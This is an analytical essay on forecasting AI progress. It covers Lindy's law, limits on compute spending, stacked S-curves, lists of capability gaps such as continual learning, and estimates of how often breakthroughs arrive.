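Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For forecasters who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of expecting a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He gives the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that erupted ten minutes ago. Even someone who knows nothing about geysers should expect the second to erupt again sooner.

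The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose a trend will last $T$ years in total, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, when it has lasted $t$ years. The fraction that has already passed, $t/T$, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $s$ more years if $T$ is at least $t+s$, which means that this fraction is at most $t/(t+s)$. So

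$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s = t$, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%.

He gets this number by assuming that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, though he asks in passing what that could even mean for AI. Under this assumption, a trend that has lasted $t$ years has a $\left(\frac{t}{t+s}\right)^{\alpha}$ chance of lasting at least $s$ more, where a larger $\alpha$ means that long-lasting trends are rarer. The random-moment argument gives $\alpha = 1$. But Alexander also says that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it has already, and with $\alpha = 1$ the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long.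 The average remaining life equals the trend's current age only if $\alpha = 2$, which raises the chance of ending within two years from 22% to 40%.

The start date matters even more. The table lists four defensible start dates and, for each, the chance that the trend ends within two years of 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, when the series for training compute below begins | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
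| 2017, Alexander's earlier date for rapid improvement | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, his usual date | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape. This arguably supports using the bottom row, because the horizon's doubling time fell sharply around 2024. On this reading, a trend can also end by speeding up, so a 50% chance that the present pace ends within two years includes both a speed-up and a slowdown. The formula doesn't give a separate probability for each.

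Forecasters also probably don't come across trends at random. Far more people study AI progress in 2026 than in 2019, because progress has become dramatic. If attention grows as a trend matures, a typical observer notices it late, and the formula overestimates how much longer it will last. People also choose to plot measures that have risen smoothly, and some of that smoothness will be luck.

Any solid knowledge of causes should override the rule. It would give a woman of 80 an even chance of living to 160, which we reject because we know how long people live. Alexander's own example is an epidemic, whose course a forecaster can predict from how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible. For AI, we know some of the causes well enough to use them in calculations.

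### Money, chips, electricity and data

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to count. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. At the slower of those speeds, a training run in 2030 would need 256 times as much compute as one in 2026. Better chips would supply part of that increase. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, roughly the long-run pace of chip improvement, it buys 3.3 times as much after four years. Spending on a single run would still have to rise nearly eightyfold, for example from $1 billion in 2026 to almost $80 billion in 2030.

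Current spending is not growing that fast. After first-quarter results, the *Financial Times* counted about $725 billion in planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77% more than in 2025, though not all of it is for AI. If spending grows 77% a year and chips improve by 35% a year, the compute bought each year grows by a factor of 2.4, doubling about every nine and a half months. Developers can keep their largest training runs growing faster than this for a while by giving them a larger share of the chips, but that share can't exceed 100%.

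The four companies' spending also can't keep growing by 77% a year for long. After four more years at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the current US economy. Investors might fund that if AI were earning trillions of dollars by then. Otherwise, spending will have to slow before 2030 or soon after, which is the main reason to expect a limit around then.

Physical supply suggests a similar period. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. In early 2025 most of its advanced capacity still went into phones, so it could have made perhaps five times as many AI chips without new factories. Making fifty times as many would require a great deal of construction. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, had revenue of $96 billion in the quarter to July 2026, slightly more than double the year before, so supply is still growing,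 although higher prices may account for part of the increase. Electricity could become harder to get. At the rate of sales in early 2025, AI chips were on course to use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%. Better chips would reduce that, but many new power plants would still be needed.

Data is less clearly a limit than it seemed a few years ago. Developers have used much of the good text on the internet, but a reasoning model can generate more training data for itself on tasks where a computer can check its solutions. The shortage remains for other tasks, so a data limit would probably slow progress in some abilities but not others.

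Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects appreciable slowing earlier than this, from 2027. Limits on scaling reinforcement learning could plausibly cause a slowdown that early. Developers initially spent very little on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek probably spent only about $1 million of compute on that stage for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. A large developer could multiply that a thousandfold in a couple of years without straining its budget. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. A curve fitted to 2024–2026 would then reflect a gain that developers can make only once. However, a slowdown as early as the first half of 2027 would contradict METR's tentative finding that Anthropic was not close to such a limit.

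A limit on inputs would slow the growth of AI capabilities but probably wouldn't stop it. Suppose the time horizon's long-run doubling time of seven months depended only on compute, which doubled every six months. If compute doubled every nine and a half months instead, the horizon would double about every eleven. If better algorithms also tripled what each unit of compute achieves every year, the same slowdown in compute would raise the horizon's doubling time only to about nine months. If compute and algorithms each improved by just 50% a year, it would rise to about 21 months. These figures are rough because nobody knows how closely the horizon tracks either input, but they suggest that input limits would make little difference to a forecast for 2027 and a very large difference to one for 2035.

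### Trends made of several S-curves

An exponential trend can outlast the methods that produced it. Each method improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. If a new method takes over just as the old one flattens, the total keeps climbing. On this view, a long trend is a series of S-curves, so a forecaster can correctly see that one method is nearing its limit but wrongly conclude that overall progress will slow.

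Ge and colleagues built a model of this kind as well. It has a logistic curve $b(d)$ for the abilities of the basic language model and another, $r(d)$, for what training in reasoning adds:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot r(d)\bigr)$$

The two parts multiply because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model. The fitted midpoint of the first curve is 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. This timing matches the handover the theory describes. The fitted midpoint for reasoning is 6 June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off.

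This model has done better than the single curve, but its forecast also looks too low. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about seven hours in July 2026. Both logistic curves were past their midpoints by then, so neither could double again, and the horizon they predict together could not quadruple. That puts the model's ceiling below 28 hours, well under the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra, if that figure is right. METR's seven-month trend was also too low.

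The paper also proves a general result about stacks, using the product of $k$ logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. At first all the curves grow together, and the product grows as $e^{kx}$. Each time a curve flattens, the growth rate falls by about $1/k$ of its original value, until the last one flattens and growth ends. A fixed set of methods therefore produces a trend that slows in steps, and the trend stays exponential only if new methods keep adding curves.

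How often new methods must arrive depends on how much each one adds. If every new method eventually multiplies the time horizon by $M$, and one arrives every $\tau$ months, the long-run doubling time is $\tau / \log_2 M$. If each method adds a factor of ten, a seven-month doubling time requires a new one about every 23 months, and a four-month doubling time about every 13. A forecaster who extends the faster trend to 2030 is assuming three or four more advances of that size. The forecaster doesn't have to name them in advance, but the forecast does depend on their arriving on time. If one comes a year after progress from the previous one has flattened, every later date on the curve slips by a year.

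There is a reasonable case for betting that a trend will continue. People who reason from causes tend to see more reasons for a slowdown than there are, because they can see the obstacles but usually can't foresee the inventions that get around them. Reasoning models appeared when many observers thought progress was stalling. Even the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, hardly interrupted the improvement of chess programs.

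Sometimes, however, no new technology arrives to continue the trend. Alexander describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown about twice as fast in 1967, so physics did not set that limit. Governments and airlines had no reason to pay for anything faster, and a forecaster could not have learned this from the curve alone.

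AI developers still have strong reasons to pay for new methods. But the supply of new methods, like other sources of AI progress, depends partly on spending, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and companies need money to hire researchers. A forecaster who expects spending to level off around 2030 should therefore also expect new methods to arrive more slowly after that, unless AI systems are doing much of the research by then.

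## Listing what current systems still cannot do

A forecaster can only extend a trend in something that has already changed. If every AI system so far has scored zero on a task, a linear or exponential trend fitted to the scores stays at zero. Erdil bases his case against extrapolation on this problem. He accepts that trends often predict improvement well once systems are at least minimally competent at a task. But he thinks they are of little use for predicting progress on tasks that systems cannot do at all, and he expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from those tasks.

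### Assuming more of the same

Erdil's main examples come from economics. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Over the following decade, developers trained neural networks that learned from examples instead of rules written by programmers. Clear criteria for success still matter, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier.

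Between 2012 and 2019 the dominant method was supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from labelled examples. Economists began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines" and to ask what would happen as prediction became cheap. Systems that write, draw and program came later. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

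The most recent example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the arithmetic. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automating them would pay in 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 30% of the labour cost on these tasks, and labour is half the total cost, so the tasks become 15% cheaper. The gain is then

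$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times \left(\frac{1}{1 - 0.15} - 1\right) \approx 0.046 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$$

Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to holding the inputs fixed for ten years. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were profitable in 46% of those, the same formula would give 4.9%.

These forecasts assumed that later systems would be better versions of the AI of their day, rather than fitting a curve to past progress. Of Erdil's cases, only Robin Hanson's century-long estimate extended a rate of progress. The evidence therefore counts mainly against assuming that future AI will resemble present AI. A forecaster who fits trends can avoid that mistake, but can also make it, because they have to choose from the measures that exist. In 2016, for example, there was a good curve for recognising photographs but none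 for writing software.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* favors following research on specific problems, whereas Erdil would reason from the resources of the human brain. It uses the physicist David Deutsch's argument that extending a trend without a theory of its cause amounts to believing in magic. The post also points out that extrapolation gives contradictory answers. Someone who starts from a general impression of fast AI progress will predict that it will continue, while someone who starts from the lack of progress on a particular problem could conclude that solving it will take centuries.

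### Ten abilities and two scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list so far. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a grouping of human mental abilities based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of the total score.

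Each ability has narrower parts, each worth a set number of points. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. A grader tries tasks of each kind on the system and decides whether it can do them. Because the questions aren't fixed, the test is harder to train for, but two graders can give the same system different scores.

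| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The two models in the table came out 29 months apart, and a straight line through their total scores reaches 100 in early 2029. If straight lines are drawn through the ten ability scores separately, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed stay flat because they did not improve between the two models. The total then stops at 77, even after every other ability has reached 10. Neither calculation is a good forecast, but the second shows that the first depends on three abilities starting to improve.

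The total can also hide how much one weakness matters. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging for this reason and proposes a measure that rewards balance. The choice of method can change the result a lot. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives both models zero because they score zero on memory storage. If GPT-5 earned a single point there, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 49%. The geometric mean probably exaggerates the problem, since GPT-5 is plainly useful without lasting memory, but in an ordinary average amnesia lowers the total no more than a slow reaction time does.

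In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a later model, so it is hard to tell whether Khoja's forecast of a score of 95 is on track.

### Poor reasoning or poor perception

A low score on such a list still has to be explained. GPT-5 lost most of its reasoning points on induction (working out a rule from examples), mainly on visual puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott think the problem is perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, which put them above most people.

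ARC-AGI is a benchmark designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In a December 2024 blog post, *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and enlarged them by duplicating every row and column. The rules stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. People's success rates on ARC puzzles do not depend on grid size.

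Some of that drop could have been luck, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. The blogger had retested 57 puzzles that o1-mini had solved before, and kept the 39 it solved again. At that rate, o1-mini would solve about 27 of the 39 on another try at the original size, so enlargement still explains most of the drop.

"Perception" is an imprecise name for this fault. The experiment separates finding the rule from handling the grid, but handling the grid includes both reading it and writing out the answer. These models received the grids as strings of digits, in which a cell and the one directly below it can be dozens of characters apart. A larger grid also requires a longer answer. In several cases OpenAI's stronger o3 model had clearly understood the rule but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

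In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the steps more carefully. They had a model describe each image separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal the pattern connecting the images, and then had a model solve the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. When GPT-4o did both, its success rate on a simplified set of ARC puzzles rose from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test of causal reasoning, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions it scored 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone.

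The ACRE result is strong evidence that LLaVA-1.5 had not been correctly recognizing what was in the pictures. But on the ARC puzzles, GPT-4o still failed four times out of five even when given the descriptions. All these models are old by 2026 standards, so the experiments are more useful for finding the cause of a weakness than for judging current systems.

### Continual learning

The score of zero for memory storage is harder to explain away. A developer trains a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and then freezes them. With continual learning, the model would keep improving with use, much as a new employee remembers facts about the job and gets better at it.

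A model can learn temporarily from its context window, the text it can take in at once. A user can paste in a company's style guide, correct a few mistakes and get better work for the rest of the session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of one strength to make up for a missing ability. They think it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. An agent that took in and produced 50 tokens (word fragments) a second would fill a million-token window in about five and a half hours. Lengthening the window takes far more computation because a standard model compares each token with all earlier ones, so ten times the length requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. The agent can summarise old material to make room, but it has to predict what will matter later.

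In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. He thinks large companies have been slow to adopt AI because it is hard to get ordinary human-like work out of language models, not because their managers are old-fashioned. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, he doesn't have to work it out again. If so, people can do some of the learning for the system by writing good instructions once and reusing them. This works best for repetitive tasks, and less well for a month-long software project in which much of what needs learning only emerges during the work.

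Developers can also train models in the skills beforehand. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which models practise using web browsers or spreadsheets. Patel argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But advance training can still be useful for models that learn on the job. People learn at work too, and they still go to school first because practising common skills in advance is more efficient than having everyone pick them up at work. The spending does suggest, though, that developers aren't counting on models being able to learn on the job within the next few months.

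Much of the recent work on memory adds a store outside the model, where the system saves facts and looks them up later. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), memory systems score between 68% and 85% on LongMemEval, which tests whether an assistant can recall facts from earlier conversations, update them and decline to answer when it lacks the information. Every correct answer is something somebody said, so a system could do well on the test without learning how a person thinks or getting better at a task.

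Tests of memory can also measure something else. *CMI-Mem* (2026) reports results on a test in which the stored facts are deliberately false, so that a system can only answer correctly from memory. One memory manager used a small model and another used a far larger one, and both scored 44.2. But the same large model wrote the final answers for both. It may have replaced some of the false facts with true ones from its training, and the test would have counted those answers as memory failures even if the memory had worked.

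It isn't clear how many of the ten points for memory storage such a system would earn. Six are for recalling things word for word or in outline, such as an address or the ending of a story, and with a good external store, it could plausibly earn several of those. The other four are for linking things together, which includes applying a user's preferences unprompted and carrying out a procedure learned earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider looking facts up in a database a substitute for real memory, so a strict grader might still give zero. Two people could therefore agree on what a 2026 system can do but disagree on whether the bottleneck has started to ease.

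### Rival lists

Continual learning appears on most lists, but the other items vary much more. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that AI may need more fundamental advances before it can model how the physical world behaves. Khoja and Hiscott cite IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta that tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. In 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* suggests that video is hard to learn from because it has no unit equivalent to a word, which a language model can predict from a fixed vocabulary. A single pixel means almost nothing, and the number of possible next frames is enormous.

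The same post stresses data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, which means learning from few examples. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar started from 971,000 games played by people, about 18.5 years of non-stop play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Language models also need enormous amounts of text during training. But the post's claim that they have made no progress on data efficiency looks too strong, because they can pick up some patterns from a few examples in their context window. The best models now score about 98% on the original ARC puzzles, each of which gives only a few examples of its rule, although some of that success may come from training on similar puzzles.

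Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and called this very fundamental. Generalisation means handling situations unlike those in the training data. If Sutskever is right, several entries on other lists could result from this one weakness. A system that generalised well would need fewer examples and might learn more easily on the job. Counting six gaps would then overstate the number of separate problems, though the underlying problem could be harder to solve than any of the six.

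Lists can also differ on whether AI has an ability that they both include. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, and GPT-5 earned it. Their sample task is to fit three European cities, with limited flights and an appointment to meet a friend, into a 14-day trip. The forum post lists planning as one of six unsolved problems, but defines it as something harder, which involves breaking a task into parts, breaking those into smaller parts, and changing course when something goes wrong partway through. A month-long software project requires this harder kind of planning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation, so a high total would not by itself mean that AI could do such a project.

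ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC benchmarks, builds its list of weaknesses from recorded failures. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two models played a set of unfamiliar games. The staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' recorded reasoning to find where they went wrong, and then looked for faults that recurred across games. This method can find weaknesses that no theory of human intelligence would suggest. However, any mistakes the coding tools make can affect the results, and a model's written reasoning does not always show why it chose a move.

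### New gaps behind the old ones

The AI 2027 forecast relies partly on a list of gaps, and one of its critics raised probably the most serious objection to this method. The critic argued that people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so when AI systems acquire the abilities on the list, they still can't do the task, and forecasters discover more gaps.

One of the forecast's authors replied that with most earlier benchmarks, it was fairly clear at the time that passing them would leave AI far from general intelligence. The author conceded that chess was a warning, because some people had thought a machine would need general intelligence to play it well. The reply is fair for benchmarks that nobody thought required general intelligence, but it doesn't show that today's lists are complete, since the people who were wrong about chess were presumably also confident.

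The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how one weakness can hide another. They examined 50 attempts at the simplified ARC puzzles and attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. Without the separate descriptions, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors. With them, perception errors fell to 24, but reasoning errors rose to 13, probably because the model reached the reasoning stage more often, not because it had become worse at reasoning. A list based on current failures is therefore likely to be too short, especially for long projects with many steps.

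A forecaster can allow for this with a simple calculation. Suppose a list contains $n$ gaps and closing each one reveals, on average, $q$ more, with $q$ below 1. The expected number to close is then

$$n + nq + nq^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-q}$$

With six gaps, the total is 12 if $q = 0.5$ and 30 if $q = 0.8$. Nobody knows the value of $q$, but people who treat their list as complete are assuming that $q$ is zero.

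A list can also include things a task doesn't require. Frey and Osborne thought a computer needed explicit rules for every contingency, but later systems worked without them. Chess turned out not to need general intelligence. In both cases, AI could do the task earlier than the experts' reasoning implied. Since lists can include too much or too little, there is reason to widen a forecast in both directions, although hidden steps probably make delay the larger risk for month-long work.

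Benchmarks built to expose gaps followed a similar pattern. Willison (2025) quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who presented ARC-AGI-2 at its launch in March 2025 as a way to find weaknesses that larger models would not fix by themselves. At the time, language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single figures, although at least two people had solved each task. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* predicted that the benchmark and its successor, ARC-AGI-3, would be clear reminders over the following years that AI was not close to AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, but by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Models can still lack general intelligence after passing such a test, but the low initial score did not indicate how long the gap would last.

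### Checking a list

A forecaster should settle the list before looking at the results. Otherwise it is too easy to drop whatever AI has just learned and add whatever it still fails at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability definition with avoiding this problem, because psychological theory fixed its categories in advance and nobody can narrow them after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. But the paper also notes that covering many kinds of ability doesn't test whether a system generalises to new conditions.

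There may be a deeper reason for that omission. Psychologists found these categories by studying how people's test scores differ. An ability that nearly every adult has to about the same degree produces few differences in scores, so it can easily go missing from the theory. Remembering what happened at work yesterday and coping with a slightly unfamiliar kitchen might both be such abilities. AI systems develop differently from people, and could be excellent at everything that distinguishes one person from another while lacking something that all people share.

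An explanation of what systems lack should also predict particular failures. If grid size is the problem, enlarging an easy puzzle should make the model fail, and shrinking a hard one should help. If memory is the problem, an agent should do about as well as a new employee on the first morning and fall behind over the following weeks. An agent that was already worse on the first morning would have some other weakness as well.

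The most informative check is to supply the missing ability by hand and see whether performance recovers. Wang and colleagues did this with image descriptions. In a rougher example from ARC Prize, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The model was the same, so much of what looked like failure to understand the games was probably trouble keeping track of them. Confirming this would take a controlled comparison that changes one feature at a time.

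The same check would work for continual learning. Researchers could ask an experienced programmer to write down everything a newcomer learns in the first month on a project, including the unwritten rules and the approaches that failed, and give these notes to an AI agent before it starts. If the agent worked as well as an established member of the team, lasting memory would be the main thing it lacked. If it did only a little better than without the notes, solving memory would bring much less than Patel expects. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because much of what people learn at work is skill they can't fully put into writing.

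## Estimating how long a bottleneck will take to fix

A forecaster can know what AI systems lack without knowing when they will have it. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel put this problem to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel could easily see that language models lack continual learning, but he had no idea whether to expect it in five years, ten or fifty. Some forecasters judge how hard the problem is and look at how long similarly hard problems have taken. Others admit they can't judge the difficulty and use a general rule about how long discoveries take.

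### Three grades of difficulty

Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into three grades. Business-as-usual engineering gradually improves known methods. A standard breakthrough is about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. A paradigm shift reshapes the field, as did the transformer, the neural-network design published in 2017 that is behind nearly all language models. They then apply these grades to the abilities on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost many points.

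| Missing ability | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Ordinary engineering | On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%; people average 88.9% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Ordinary engineering | Models do better on visual puzzles in text form, so the fault is probably perception |
| Auditory processing | Ordinary engineering | A start-up, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the big developers |
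| Working memory | Ordinary engineering | On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7% |
| Memory retrieval | Ordinary engineering | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions on one test; Anthropic's models did so far less often |
| Speed | Ordinary engineering | Models get faster and cheaper every year at the same level of performance |
| Long-term memory storage | Standard breakthrough | Leading developers are working on it and have several ideas |

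The evidence for these grades is strongest for hearing and memory retrieval, because one company has already done what the others need to do. For vision and working memory, the evidence is a trend. GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o and scored 27 points higher on SPACE, and at that pace models would gain the remaining 18 points by about June 2026. Grading vision this way is still extrapolation, but on a narrower measure. The evidence is weakest for understanding how physical objects behave, which Khoja and Hiscott count as part of vision. The best models scored barely above chance on the test Khoja and Hiscott chose, so there was no trend to extend. They expect improvement mainly because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

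The grade for memory storage relies heavily on what company leaders said in August 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called memory a key missing ability, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that ideas close to existing ones might supply it. These leaders know about unpublished research, but they also have reasons to sound confident.

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a model scoring above 95 on the ten-ability test will be publicly released by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This is largely a forecast about memory, because a model with no memory storage would score 90 even if it were perfect at everything else. However, a lenient grader who accepted an external store of notes as plain recall could give a 96 to a system that never got better at its job.

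The article contains no calculation linking the grades to the dates, but the dates imply about a 20% chance of success each year between October 2025 and the end of 2028. After that, the chance rises to about 37% a year if the goal has not yet been reached. A rising rate makes sense if several improvements must all be finished before the score can pass 95.

### Disagreement about the grade for memory

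Expert estimates for continual learning span this whole scale. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A model's knowledge is spread across its weights, so adjusting them to store something new can overwrite what was there. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago. It also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. If that is right, making models bigger will not solve the problem.

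Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI nevertheless thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, according to the same article. If he is right, the fix would be ordinary engineering. Google has published designs that might qualify as a breakthrough. One of them, Titans, puts a small memory module beside a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens.

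Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. But he thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, so on his view a cure for forgetting would leave most of the work undone. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik go further, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026). They propose what sounds like a paradigm shift, a design in which one part learns by observing, another by acting, and a third determines how to combine them.

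Some of this disagreement is about the goal. Lambert would accept a good substitute for human learning, whereas Dupoux and colleagues want a machine that explores and adapts as a toddler does. Before turning any of the grades into a date, a forecaster has to decide which of these the month-long software project needs, and the substitute may well be enough.

### How often breakthroughs come

Estimating how long a bottleneck will take to fix requires a rate of progress as well as a grade of its difficulty. Karpathy told Patel that it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He said this was an intuition, based on about 15 years of seeing how predictions in the field turned out. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult, and on balance ten years felt right. He also recalled two or three "seismic shifts" in his career, which over 15 years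 is one every five to seven and a half years.

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) describes a slow scenario and a fast one. In the slow scenario, advances on the scale of transformers and reasoning models come only every few years, and by 2035 AI has disrupted some companies and job markets without drastically changing the world. In the fast scenario, AGI arrives within three or four years, where AGI means AI that can replace people cost-effectively in over 95% of economic activity. Newman expects this would take at least one breakthrough a year as big as reasoning models, and he counts only one major breakthrough in the 22 months from GPT-4 to o3. He treats transformers and reasoning models as advances of similar size, but Khoja and Hiscott put them in different grades, so forecasters can't simply apply his slow rate to their standard breakthroughs.

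Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) lists four advances since 2010: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. This gives another rate of one advance every four years.

The number of breakthroughs required matters as much as the rate. Suppose they arrive at random, with $m$ expected over the period in question. The chance of getting at least $n$ is

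$$P(\text{at least } n) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!}$$

The table applies this to a period of four years.

| Average time between breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 91% | 76% |
| 22 months | 89% | 64% | 37% |
| 4 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |

Khoja and Hiscott think one breakthrough may be enough for AGI. Newman thinks it needs several, including continual learning and some way to handle messy problems that can't be separated from their surroundings. If breakthroughs arrive at random, averaging one every four years, the chance of getting enough of them within four years is 63% if AGI needs one and 8% if it needs three.

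Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that every breakthrough solves one of the required problems. If only half do, the chance of at least one useful breakthrough within four years falls from 63% to 39%. The rates are also unreliable, because people compile lists of breakthroughs in hindsight. By then they have forgotten older, moderate advances but still remember recent ones, which makes progress seem to be speeding up.

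### Two estimates from ignorance

Alexander is replying to people who say that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He grants that they can't and asks how long a new paradigm would take. Since the transformer is nine years old, Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine more years for an advance of that size, and a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

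The rule is unreliable soon after a breakthrough because it assumes it is being applied at a random moment, which is more reasonable after nine years than after one. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75% chance of another advance that big by 2021, but by Alexander's count none has come yet. In 1968, a year after an early layered network on his list, it would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1969, but the next one he lists is from 2010.

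Counting past advances gives similar numbers. There have been two advances at least as big as the transformer since 2010, including the transformer itself. That is one every eight years, which implies a 31% chance of another within three years. Starting the count in 1967 gives three advances in 59 years, which lowers the chance to 14%. Alexander's 25% is a sensible figure between the two.

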